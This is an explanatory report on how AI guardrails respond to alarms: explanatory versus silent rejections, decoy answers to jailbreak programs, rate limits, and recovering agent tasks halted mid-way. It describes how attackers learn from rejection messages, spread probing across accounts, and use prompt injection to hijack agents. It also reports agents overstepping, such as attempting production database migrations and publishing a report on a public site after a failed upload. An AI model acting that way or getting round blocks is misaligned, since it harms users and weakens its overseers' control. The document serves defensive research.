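FORK trains the guardrail and the attacker by revising a written library of advice for each, without changing any model's weights. The guardrail's library covers which actions to approve and what to write after a rejection. Some rules stay fixed throughout training. A rejection message must describe a problem that others can check, must not reveal how the guardrail detected it, and must not suggest a fix that someone could satisfy just by claiming something. The guardrail must also decide before it writes the message.

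Training works like this:

1. Man and colleagues wrote 65 pairs of goals, each with a legitimate goal and a harmful one in the same simulated environment.
2. The attacker makes five attempts at the harmful goal. It reads every public message and takes what it learned into the next attempt.
3. A program checks what actually changed in the environment, so an agent's claim of success doesn't count.
4. A language model compares the successes and failures and drafts lessons. If an attack succeeds after a rejection, the message may have revealed too much or the guardrail may have approved something it shouldn't have. If the legitimate task succeeds after a rejection, the message was probably useful.
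5. Another step turns these lessons into revisions of the library. The two sides take turns for four rounds each.

The attacker's revisions use only what a real attacker could see, while the guardrail's use the full record, including whether the attacker later exploited a message. The guardrail's training also includes legitimate tasks with no attacker, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

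Each side practises against a mixture of the other's earlier versions. Let Mᵢⱼ be the share of harmful goals that attacker version i achieves against guardrail version j, and let xᵢ and yⱼ be how often each version appears in the mixture. The overall attack success rate is:

Σᵢⱼ xᵢ Mᵢⱼ yⱼ

The attackers' mixture maximizes their success rate against the guardrails' best reply, and the guardrails' mixture minimizes that rate against the attackers' best reply. Suppose an old attacker succeeds 60 percent of the time against the newest guardrail and 20 percent against an older one, while the newest attacker has the reverse rates. If the newest guardrail practised only against the newest attacker, it would miss its worst weakness, the old attacker. The attackers' best mixture uses each attacker half the time, which yields a 40 percent success rate against either guardrail.

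Some of the resulting advice deals with leaks that build up over several messages. If the guardrail rejects a payment because the account isn't on a confidential list, it may state that this account isn't approved. But it shouldn't reveal whether other accounts are approved, because an attacker could work out the list from a series of replies.

### What explanations cost

Man and colleagues compared the three kinds of message on 474 scenarios with a legitimate user and an attacker who read everything. The agent was Qwen3-Next-80B, and the guardrail ran on Qwen3-32B. They counted a goal as achieved if any of five attempts succeeded.

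| Guardrail | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed under attack | Legitimate tasks completed with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Silent, before training | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Explanatory, before training | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| Learned | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

Before training, explanations let through 9 percentage points more attacks than silence did and rescued only 1.5 points more legitimate tasks, even though the guardrail already had the fixed rules about what to keep out of its messages. After training, attack success was almost as low as with silence, and the agent completed 9.8 points more of the legitimate tasks.

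Even before training, the silent guardrail provided almost all of the protection, cutting attack success from 95 to 30.3 percent. Training mostly made the agent more useful. A second comparison, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail, shows that this gain came mainly from the messages. When the guardrail's decisions were learned but its message was fixed, the agent completed 60.1 percent of legitimate tasks under attack. Learned messages raised this to 86.1 percent, while attack success stayed at about 22 percent.

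The attacker also needed to read the messages during training. When Man and colleagues hid the messages, attack success against the finished guardrail was 39.5 percent, no better than with the untrained explanations.

Across three agents, FORK with Sonnet 4.5 reduced attack success from 78.4 to 14.1 percent on average, compared with 55.0 percent for the best competing guardrail. Part of that gap may come from Sonnet 4.5, a strong general model, rather than from FORK's method. However, FORK also did better than its competitors when it ran on the smaller Qwen3-32B.

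Man and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run might give a different result for the learned messages. This doesn't affect the comparison between silence and untrained explanations, because neither of those guardrails was trained. Counting the best of five attempts also overstates how useful the system is to somebody who tries once. An attacker who could study the finished guardrail at length might find weaknesses that the training attacker missed.

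Much of FORK's advantage depends on knowing what the real user asked for. In an ordinary chat, the person asking may be the attacker, and there is no separate trusted request to compare against. The advice to avoid stating a test still applies there. The full notice in the kitchen-sink example follows this advice because it describes no test that a reworded request could pass.

### Decoy answers

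Another approach is to give the attacker false feedback. Zhao and colleagues' system, ProAct, replaces refusals with decoys, which are harmless answers that look as if the attack succeeded. When the target model refuses a request, one language model confirms the refusal and passes on a few words about the topic. A second writes a reply that seems to comply, such as a promise of detailed instructions followed by meaningless code. A third judges whether the reply looks harmful and, if it doesn't, explains why. The second model revises the reply until it passes or the system reaches a limit on tries.

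An automated attack usually stops when its own judge marks a response as a success, so a convincing decoy can end it early. With decoys, PAIR's success rate on HarmBench fell from 57 to 3 percent against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The success rate of X-Teaming, a stronger multi-turn attack, fell from 100 to 52 percent on the same model and from 54 to 29 percent on GPT-5-mini. Across four benchmarks and four attacks, the average reduction ranged from 11 points for GPT-5-mini, which was already fairly robust, to 61 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

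These rates come from the attack programs' own reports, and the decoys were designed to fool automated judges. If a program counted decoys as successes, its reported success rate should rise, so the published reductions depend on some way of telling decoys from real successes. Errors in telling them apart would make the reductions look larger or smaller than they were.

Soosahabi and Namsani (2026) test the idea better, using their own kind of decoy, in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*. They had two other language models check the attackers' reported successes, and inspected the cases where the two disagreed. Against a guardrail that blocked harmful answers, an attack program called GPTFuzz reported success on 23 of 50 goals, but only 10 of the answers were actually harmful. With decoys instead, it reported 48 successes, and none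 were real. On a second model, which had lost its ability to refuse, real successes fell from 10 to 1.

They also explain when decoys should work. Suppose a guardrail misses a share β of harmful answers and the attacker recognises every real success. With plain blocking, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − β)ᴺ

If β is 1 percent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one real answer. Suppose the guardrail sends decoys, and half of them fool the attacker's judge. After 100 attempts, the attacker has about 50 apparent successes, of which about one is real. An attacker who can check only one of them has about a 2 percent chance of finding a real answer, but one who can check all 50 still has a 63 percent chance, because the decoys don't remove any real answers.

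So decoys are useful only when they are hard for the attacker to check. Testing a chemical procedure takes time and materials and carries some risk, but an attacker can run malicious code immediately. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude cases where the attacker can easily verify every attempt.

Decoys may work even when an attacker knows they might be there, because an attacker who suspects every finding will also discard some real ones. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tested decoys in a different setting, where defenders place them in software to distract AI agents looking for security flaws. An agent warned about possible decoys confirmed 37.2 percent fewer real flaws in software that had them than in software that didn't.

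### When a decoy reaches an honest user

Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct has no effect on usefulness, but their test is too narrow to support that claim. They used IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about things like format and length. A model has little reason to refuse those requests, so the decoys would hardly ever appear. A better test would include harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake, because those users would be the ones harmed by decoys.

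*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a competition in which people defended computer systems against attack. All the requests were legitimate, but models refused 12.2 percent of them. ProAct could have turned those 291 refusals into fake answers. A defender who gets a refusal can look for help elsewhere, but one who gets a fake answer might spend part of an emergency trying to decode nonsense, or might trust a false instruction.

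In the earlier example, 16 percent of alarms were true, so a system that sent a decoy on every alarm would send 84 of every 100 to innocent people. Soosahabi and Namsani acknowledge that the same false alarms trigger both decoys and blocking. But a false alarm does more harm when it triggers a decoy, because the user doesn't notice it. Hidden degradation has the same problem, and both break the same rule in Anthropic's constitution.

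A vague decoy would do less damage than a false one. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that delays suspected attackers with ambiguous and unhelpful replies. An innocent user flagged by mistake might lose some time but would be less likely to act on a false instruction.

A provider could also reserve decoys for accounts that already look suspicious. In the earlier example, 95 percent of alarms on such accounts were true. But several alarms from one account aren't independent evidence. The chemistry student who triggers four false alarms in an afternoon triggers them all for the same reason, and would be among the first to receive decoy answers.

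### Decoys in open-weight models

A provider can't send decoys to somebody who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained the deception into the weights instead. The model normally refuses dangerous requests, but if someone edits the weights to remove its refusals, it gives fluent answers in which a critical detail is often wrong.

The method met its targets on seven of eight models. After attackers removed the refusals, 51 to 90 percent of those models' answers to hazardous requests had a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models. An automated judge produced these figures, and correcting them with an expert's ratings roughly halved the increase.

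Asking repeatedly can undo much of the protection. By combining 64 answers to each question, a simulated attacker reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 8.3 percent of prompts on one model and 62.5 percent on another. A wrong procedure can still be dangerous. Russinovich found that 6.9 percent of the defended models' answers might be more dangerous than the correct version, compared with 1.3 percent of the undefended models' flawed answers.

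Users of the original model are much less exposed to false answers than they would be with ProAct, because the model is meant to give them only after somebody edits its weights. But people share modified models, and someone who downloads one for an innocent purpose could get confident false answers without warning.

### Limiting attempts without deception

A provider can also make honest responses less useful to attackers, or limit how many an attacker can collect. Under Kaneko and Baldwin's formula, halving what each response leaks has about the same effect as halving the number of attempts.

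An attacker learns less from a refusal that names only a broad category. Anthropic's sample explanation for a refusal under its cybersecurity category is only that the request could enable cyber harm, which an attacker asking about malware already knows. The category usually stays the same through dozens of rewordings, so it doesn't show which came closer to succeeding. A numerical score, like the ones in Google's API, can change with every rewording, so an app should keep it in the developer's logs and not display it to users.

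Rate limits restrict the number of attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker limited to ten a day has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding that day. Ten requests a day would be far too few for ordinary users, so some systems count only blocked requests. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) describes a tutoring program that slows a student down or imposes a break after several blocked messages in a row. The researchers tested the program on a fixed set of separate prompts, so they have no results for this feature.

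Other systems look for patterns across requests. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests watching for long runs of nearly identical prompts and for accounts that repeatedly stop just short of their quota. AdvGuard, the system in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), links related queries within a session and blocks the rest of the session if the queries together look like an attempt to extract the developer's hidden instructions.

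All these limits are weaker against an attacker with many accounts. With 50 accounts, ten attempts a day become 500, and the chance of success in the example rises from 10 to 99 percent. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies this problem for attackers who want to copy a model. Each of their accounts sends about as many queries as a normal user, so none stands out, and a provider has to find a pattern across accounts, for example 50 among 100,000.

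Spreading requests over many accounts doesn't reduce what an attacker pays for refusals, because the total cost depends on the number of attempts. Where Anthropic charges for refusals that come before any text, one false alarm on a 412-token request costs a person almost nothing, while a thousand such attempts cost as much as 412,000 tokens of input. That may discourage casual mass probing, but a well-funded attacker could easily afford it. Early refusals in the cybersecurity category are free, but those requests still count towards the customer's rate limit.

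Suspending an account stops an attacker for longer than a cooldown, but it needs better evidence than a count of alarms. The chemistry student's alarms come from different questions, while someone probing the filter tends to send the same request with small changes. Innocent people also repeat themselves, especially after a "try again" error message. If the notice points them to a question the model will answer, fewer of them will look like attackers, and the accounts that keep sending reworded versions of the same dangerous request will be easier to identify.

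## When the alarm fires in the middle of an agent's task

An agent acts through tool calls, which can edit a file or send a payment, so cutting it off can leave the user with an unfinished job rather than the unfinished text a chatbot would leave. For example, if a system halts an agent after it has paid a supplier but before it has recorded the payment, the next person to check the accounts will see an unpaid bill and may pay it again.

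Backtracking can't undo a tool call that has already run. If the agent has made a payment, deleting the call from the conversation doesn't return the money, and it removes the agent's record of having paid. Clearing the conversation after a refusal, as Anthropic's sample code does, can erase the agent's only list of what it has changed. In Managed Agents, Anthropic ends a refused turn and the session goes idle, which prevents new damage but doesn't finish or reverse what the agent has started.

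### Before, during and after a tool call

The right response depends on how far the tool call has got. Until the software runs it, the call has changed nothing outside the conversation, so blocking it only causes a delay.

While the model is writing the call, the call is only text, and the system can discard it. But the software must never run a partial call. In SQL, the standard database language, the command to delete one customer's record starts with "DELETE FROM customers", followed by a condition that identifies the customer. If a halt cuts the command off after those three words and the software runs it anyway, it deletes every customer's record.

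After a tool call has run, the system can only try to repair the damage. It can easily delete a new file, but it can't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again.

An alarm may also come several calls late. If an agent reads a malicious instruction before its second call and a monitor raises an alarm at the fifth, calls two to four may be harmful too, and blocking the fifth doesn't undo them.

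### A migration that stops at step 4 of 7

Suppose the hardware shop from the leaflet example uses an agent to move its 40,000 customer records into a new database table. The plan has seven steps:

1. Back up the old table.
2. Create the new table.
3. Pause orders on the website, so that no record changes during the copying.
4. Copy the records in batches of 1,000.
5. Check the new table against the old one.
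6. Switch the website to the new table and reopen orders.
7. Delete the old table.

The agent has copied 24 batches in 12 minutes. The new table rejects some old addresses because of their format, so the agent prepares a call that would send the next batch to a free address-cleaning website. A guardrail raises an alarm because customer data is about to leave the company.

A bare halt would protect the data but leave the shop closed, because orders stopped at step 3. At 30 orders an hour, the shop would lose 120 orders if nobody noticed for four hours. A better response has six parts:

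1. Block the pending action. The batch stays in the shop, and the agent can't change any data until the system knows what state everything is in.
2. Establish what has already happened. The system reads the database and the log of past calls instead of relying on the agent's account. It finds 24,000 records in the new table, and an earlier test call that sent 50 addresses to the same website.
3. Bring the task to a safe state. The old table is complete and the website still uses it, so the system reopens orders.
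4. Undo whatever is reversible. The system deletes the partial copy, which would go out of date as customers changed their details, and keeps the backup. It can't recall the 50 addresses.
5. Report. The owner learns that the migration has stopped, that the shop is open on the old table, and that 50 addresses went to another company.
6. Continue with the permitted part, or stop. The migration itself is legitimate, so the agent could start again and correct the addresses with a program on the shop's own computer. Because some data has already leaked, the owner should decide this first.

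The agent should reopen orders before deleting the copy because reopening is quick and stops the losses. However, it will later have to repeat 12 minutes of copying with the shop closed, which loses about six orders. Keeping orders paused while the owner decides loses one order every two minutes, so waiting is better only if the owner is likely to answer within about 12 minutes.

The system also needs to be able to carry out the repair. A guardrail that blocks every command after an alarm would block the command to reopen orders. But letting the agent do the cleanup would be risky, since it may be following an attacker's instructions, particularly when the cleanup involves deleting a table. The shop could write the recovery commands before the migration starts and let separate software run only those.

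The nearest safe state changes as the task goes on.

| Alarm during | What a bare halt leaves | Nearest safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2 | A backup and perhaps an empty table | The shop is already safe |
| Steps 3 to 5 | A closed shop and an incomplete or unchecked copy | Orders open on the old table |
| Step 6 | Parts of the website on different tables | The old table if it has every order, otherwise the new one |
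| Step 7 | The website on the new table and the old one perhaps gone | The new table, with the backup kept |

Once customers have placed orders through the new table, going back to the old one would lose those orders, so it is usually safer to finish the switch than to undo it.

Developers can prepare for a halt when they design the task. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent copied all the records in one transaction, a halt would leave an empty table instead of 24,000 records. The shop would still be closed, because the website's settings are outside the transaction. Before making a payment, the agent can save a record marked "pending" with a unique reference number. Anyone who finds that record after a halt can ask the bank whether the payment went through.

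### Blocking one action and continuing the task

In the migration, the guardrail only needed to prevent the upload. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue et al., 2026) compared ending a task after an alarm with letting the agent try something else. Its detector, TS-Guard, reads the user's request, the agent's history and the proposed tool call. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the action is connected to an attack, and whether the action is safe. During training, it lost a third of the reward for each wrong judgement.

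They tested TS-Guard inside LlamaFirewall, an existing system that ends the task when it detects an attack, and inside their own system, TS-Flow. TS-Flow gives the analysis to the agent before the call runs, so that the agent can change its plan. These are the results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks:

| Agent | Response to an alarm | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed |
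|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No guardrail | 56.16% | 26.87% |
| GPT-4o | End the task | 0.95% | 20.79% |
| GPT-4o | Give feedback and continue | 1.16% | 42.78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No guardrail | 17.59% | 42.57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | End the task | 1.05% | 36.46% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Give feedback and continue | 1.79% | 42.72% |

With GPT-4o, feedback was almost as safe as ending the task, and the agent completed twice as many tasks. LlamaFirewall also filtered the agent's inputs, so the two systems didn't detect attacks in exactly the same way. Still, this is good evidence that the way guardrails respond to an alarm causes much of the loss in usefulness.

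The content of the feedback matters too. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attacks on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 86.5 percent of the time without a guardrail. When the agent received only a safety rating, the rate fell to 26.04 percent. With the full analysis it fell to 7 percent, and the agent also completed more tasks. These attacks didn't adapt to the feedback, though, and FORK's experiments showed that an attacker who reads a guardrail's explanations can exploit them.

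TS-Flow also relies on the agent to follow its advice, which Mou and colleagues say agents sometimes fail to do. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this to be a serious problem with several other guardrails. On average, those guardrails detected 58.57 percent of prompt injections. They stopped only about 37 percent of the attacks they detected, and the agent completed the user's original task in only about 2 percent of cases.

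Their own system, TRIAD, checks the agent's revised plan before anything runs. Its guardrail model makes one of three decisions:

- "Proceed" lets the action run.
- "Update" sends the agent an explanation and asks for a new plan, which the guardrail then checks. The agent gets up to three attempts.
- "Refuse" tells the agent to decline and ends the task.

Sun and colleagues trained the guardrail on 5,288 recorded agent runs. Runs were labeled "update" if an attacker had hijacked a legitimate task and "refuse" if the user had asked for something harmful. In the migration, the right decision would be "update", with an explanation that the shop never asked the agent to share customer data.

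They tested TRIAD with four agents on attacks hidden in tool results. The averages were:

| Guardrail | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.95% | 41.53% |
| TRIAD with an untrained guardrail model | 5.40% | 26.53% |
| TRIAD with the trained guardrail model | 7.80% | 72.68% |

The untrained model stopped slightly more attacks, but mostly by getting the agent to give up. In every 100 attacked tasks, the trained model let through 2.4 more attacks but rescued about 46 more tasks. It is the better choice unless a successful attack is more than about 19 times as bad as a failed task. An attack could easily be that bad for an agent that makes bank transfers, but probably not for an agent that tidies a calendar.

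Agents usually revised their plans quickly. Of 1,885 "update" decisions, 93.4 percent led to "proceed" or "refuse" at the next check, and only 2.5 percent used up all the attempts. Each extra round delays the task, because both models have to run again.

Sun and colleagues also report a large advantage over ToolSafe, which completed only 10 to 16 percent of tasks in their tests of these attacks. Mou and colleagues measured 49 and 58 percent on the same benchmark. The two groups used different agents, and Sun and colleagues changed some of the benchmark's settings, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

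Neither system undoes the effects of earlier tool calls. If TRIAD's decision at step 4 were "refuse", the agent would decline politely and make no more tool calls, but the shop would stay closed.

### Discarding a call as the model writes it

Some actions are harmful only when they happen out of sequence. For example, a customer-service agent may look up a customer's order only after the customer has proved who they are. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that lets developers write such rules in a formal language. It checks them with a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.

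With an open-weight model, Agent-C works like this:

1. The model writes the name of a tool, then its arguments, such as an order number. If an argument is of the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument and the model writes it again.
2. When the call is complete, Agent-C looks up any facts it needs, such as who placed the order.
3. The solver checks whether the call, added to everything the agent has done so far, would break a rule. If not, the call runs.
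4. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C discards it back to the start of the tool's name and the model tries again. The conversation before that point stays intact.
5. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C records an error message for the model to read at its next step.

This is backtracking applied to actions, without the risk of leaked output, because a call that Agent-C discards has never run.

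Commercial providers don't expose all the token probabilities that this method needs, so with their models Agent-C has to request the whole call again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two versions on Qwen3-8B in retail tasks. Regenerating whole calls discarded about 257 tokens per run, and the agent completed 36.5 percent of tasks. With the finer method, it discarded 18 tokens per run and completed 42.1 percent.

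All five models tested followed the rules in every run with Agent-C. In 17 retail scenarios where the user tried to make the agent break the shop's policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29 percent of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. On ordinary retail tasks, its completion rate rose from 76.5 to 80.5 percent with Agent-C.

Agent-C's perfect compliance is not very surprising, because it is designed to run only calls that satisfy the rules. The absence of harm is stronger evidence, since the researchers judged it against separate lists of malicious actions. Task completion improved partly because the scoring gave no credit for tasks in which the agent broke a rule. Agent-C made Qwen3-32B about 44 percent slower on ordinary tasks.

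Agent-C's rules can also require an action later in the task. One example requires an agent that opens a file to close it eventually. The hardware shop could require the agent to reopen orders after pausing them. If the agent tried to finish with orders still paused, Agent-C would mark the run as ending in an error. But it wouldn't reopen orders, and its formal guarantee doesn't cover runs that end this way. Software that watches for this error could run the shop's recovery commands.

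### When stopping is itself dangerous

Unlike a database, a car keeps moving while the agent thinks of a new plan. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that an agent can cause a crash by refusing to steer as a car approaches an obstacle. Their guardrail, ReGuard, uses a safety filter, an idea from control engineering. A monitor predicts whether the agent's next action would make a later failure unavoidable, and if so, a fallback policy chooses a different action.

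Leaving out chance, the monitor scores an action a in situation s as:

Q(s, a) = min(ℓ(s′), V(s′))

Here s′ is the situation after the action, ℓ(s′) is its distance from failure, and V(s′) is the closest the system will later come to failure if it does everything it can to stay safe. The distance is negative once the system has failed. If the score is positive, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

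One of their tests involves a shopping agent that must get a cart below $50 and can remove only a few items before checkout. As a smaller example, suppose a cart holds items costing $30, $25, $20, $12 and $8, a total of $95, and the agent can remove two. If only the total at checkout counts, the score is how far below $50 the agent can still get the total. Removing the $8 item lowers the total, but the agent can then get no lower than $57, by removing the $30 item next. The score is −7, so the guardrail steps in. Removing the $25 item first scores +10, because the agent can then remove the $30 item and reach $40.

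Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In a simulated driving test, ReGuard reached the goal safely 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 39.5 percent for GPT-5, which was set to minimal reasoning and had no special training. In the shopping test, ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts and the original Llama model succeeded with five, though eight carts are too few to conclude much.

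They also trained a guardrail that could only stop the car. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever the guardrail intervened, when a real car would still have been moving. Agents with this guardrail reached the goal no more often than agents without one.

Adding a separate recovery policy to this guardrail barely helped. Its monitor had learned to detect when the next action would cause a crash, and by then it was often too late to avoid it. An agent's monitor should therefore raise the alarm while the agent can still reach a safe state. In the migration, an alarm about a faulty copy is far more useful at step 5 than at step 7, when the old table is about to be removed.

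ReGuard needs a simulator that shows which actions lead to failure, and few office tasks have one. It also overestimated its ability to recover. In the driving test, it flagged only 56 percent of the actions after which its fallback policy would have failed.

### What Claude Code does after a block

Anthropic has built blocking and continuing into Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions, as the user previously did. In one of the past incidents the company logged, an agent attempted migrations on a production database, the live one that a business depends on. In these incidents the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

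Auto mode checks only some of the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, because the user can review the edits through version control. Most other actions, such as system commands and web requests, go to the classifier. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, and the classifier reasons only about the actions this filter flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

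When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks a person. If the agent is running without an interface, the process terminates instead.

Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for the full system:

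| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full system | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real tool calls and the last from 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The 17 percent comes from only 52 real incidents, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't given permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

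Even this low false-alarm rate would be a problem if every block ended the session. If errors were independent, a task with 200 harmless checked actions would have a 55 percent chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). In auto mode, a false block usually requires only one retry. But 5,000 harmless actions would produce about 20 false blocks on average, so a very long task could reach the limit without the agent doing anything wrong. If that happened during an unattended migration, terminating the process would leave the shop closed. Anyone who runs such a task should have a recovery script that starts when the process ends.

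Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would use auto mode from August 14. In a test Anthropic commissioned, auto mode blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands, far more than human testers did. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10 percent of sessions include at least one block, so ending the session at every block would interrupt a lot of work.

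Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about what an action would destroy. Before a command runs that could discard unsaved code changes, the classifier's input now shows which changes exist. This resembles the second part of the migration procedure, but happens before the damage instead of afterwards.

In one incident at the company, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. Turning to the address-cleaning website in the migration is the same kind of mistake, because an ordinary obstacle leads the agent to a more dangerous method. A guardrail's block is also an obstacle, so the agent's next few actions after a block need particularly careful checking.

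### Should a model abandon a task it has started?

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that the model should ideally raise concerns before starting a task, because an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. Anthropic compares Claude to a surgeon with concerns about an operation, who should decline it beforehand rather than stop partway through.

That advice works for problems the model can foresee. The migration agent could have asked at the start whether it was allowed to use outside services, but it couldn't have objected then to an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a file it didn't read until step 4.

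The constitution also tells Claude that when it has doubts, it should choose the most cautious option, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. At step 4, declining to continue isn't clearly cautious, since it leaves the shop closed. The agent can follow both pieces of advice by refusing the upload and still making the calls that reopen the shop. Anthropic sets absolute limits for a few extreme harms, such as helping with a biological weapon, and refusing never violates them. In those cases the agent should stop the harmful work immediately, even if that leaves the task half-finished.

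OpenAI puts more emphasis on limiting what might need undoing. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says that controlling side effects and staying within bounds reduce the impact of a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). It also tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, and to ask when appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world effects. By this standard, the migration agent could choose the batch size itself but should probably ask before closing the shop.

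Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This is similar to auto mode's instruction not to get around a block. Microsoft's rule would forbid trying a second address-cleaning website after the guardrail had blocked the first. The shop would still need a way for the task to fail safely while orders are open and the old table is in use.

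This kind of rule matters more as agents work for longer. OpenAI warns that the persistence that helps a model solve hard problems also gives it more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of a model designed for very long tasks, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the safeguards, and restored access under monitoring.

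An agent that continues after a block needs to distinguish a safer method from a workaround. One test is whether the new action would still cause the harm the block was meant to prevent. Correcting the addresses on the shop's own computer would avoid that harm because the data never leaves. Sending them to a different website, or to the first website in batches too small to trigger the alarm, would still cause it.

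## Bringing in a person

A system that can't determine whether an action is safe can pass the decision to a person. That person may be the user, the operator (the company that built the app), a reviewer at the provider (the company that runs the model), or someone else, such as a relative or the police. These people differ in how much they know and how quickly they can answer.

### Four kinds of escalation

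| Who decides or hears | What they learn | How fast a decision can come | What the model does while it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The action the agent wants to take | Seconds if the user is watching, hours if not | Holds that action and does other permitted work |
| The operator | The alert, and usually the log of the task | Minutes to days | Stops in a safe state, if the alert triggers a pause |
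| The provider's reviewers | The flagged conversation and related activity on the account | About an hour at best, sometimes days | Gives a safe answer or none |
| An outside party | Whatever the provider sends | After the review, so hours to days | Points the user to help, or has already ended the chat |

Users are the fastest people to reach, and they know what they meant to ask for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an OpenAI browsing agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines the riskiest tasks. Amazon's agent service has a "return of control" feature that lets the user change the details of an action instead of only approving or rejecting it.

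Asking the user helps only if the user would object to the harm. The hardware shop's owner would probably have stopped the agent from uploading customer addresses. But someone who wants to make toxic gas will confirm the request, so an alarm about the user's intentions has to go to somebody else.

The other three kinds are too slow for a half-finished answer. At 60 tokens a second, a model writes 10,800 tokens in the three minutes a reviewer might need to read a case. The system has to halt, redirect or hold the answer first, and the reviewer decides what happens afterwards. If the householder has already breathed in fumes, three minutes is too long to wait for first-aid advice, so the model should give that advice while the rest of the answer is on hold.

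### How many reviewers it would take

In the earlier example, a detector raised 595 alarms per million exchanges, of which 95 were true. A service with 100 million exchanges a day would have 59,500 alarms a day. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take 2,975 hours. If each reviewer can read cases for six hours per shift, the provider would need about 496 reviewers on duty every day, or nearly 700 on staff if each works five days a week.

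A second automated check can cut this load. Suppose it passes on 90 percent of the true alarms and 10 percent of the false ones:

| | Without a second check | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms sent to reviewers | 9,500 | 8,550 |
| False alarms sent to reviewers | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Reviewer-hours a day | 2,975 | 678 |
| Share of cases that are true | 16% | 63% |

The check saves more than three-quarters of the work but drops 950 harmful exchanges a day. It also can't recover the 500 that the first detector never flagged. To find out what the check misses, the provider can have people read a random sample of the exchanges it drops. In this example, a sample of 500 would take 25 hours to read and contain about ten harmful exchanges.

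OpenAI has reported an improvement of this kind for images of child sexual abuse. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), its new classifier scores each image to guide human reviewers. In early tests with partner companies, it flagged 48 percent fewer images and caught the same number of abusive ones. A similar gain here would cut the review load from 2,975 hours to 1,547. The result doesn't show how many abusive images both the old and new methods missed.

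Three minutes is also an average, and a few hard cases can take up most of the time. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the 13,550 remaining cases needs an hour-long discussion among twelve people. Those discussions would take about 1,630 person-hours a day, more than twice as much as all the first reviews.

### Why people approve dangerous actions

A person who sees hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts in Claude Code. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the prompts are probably for safe commands that a careful user would approve too.

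The test of auto mode that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence, because the commands in it were known to be dangerous. According to the website Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 percent, compared with auto mode's 89 percent. Testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Longer sessions may also have involved different people or harder tasks, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. But even early in a session, testers missed about five out of six, which suggests that many people can't recognise a dangerous command.

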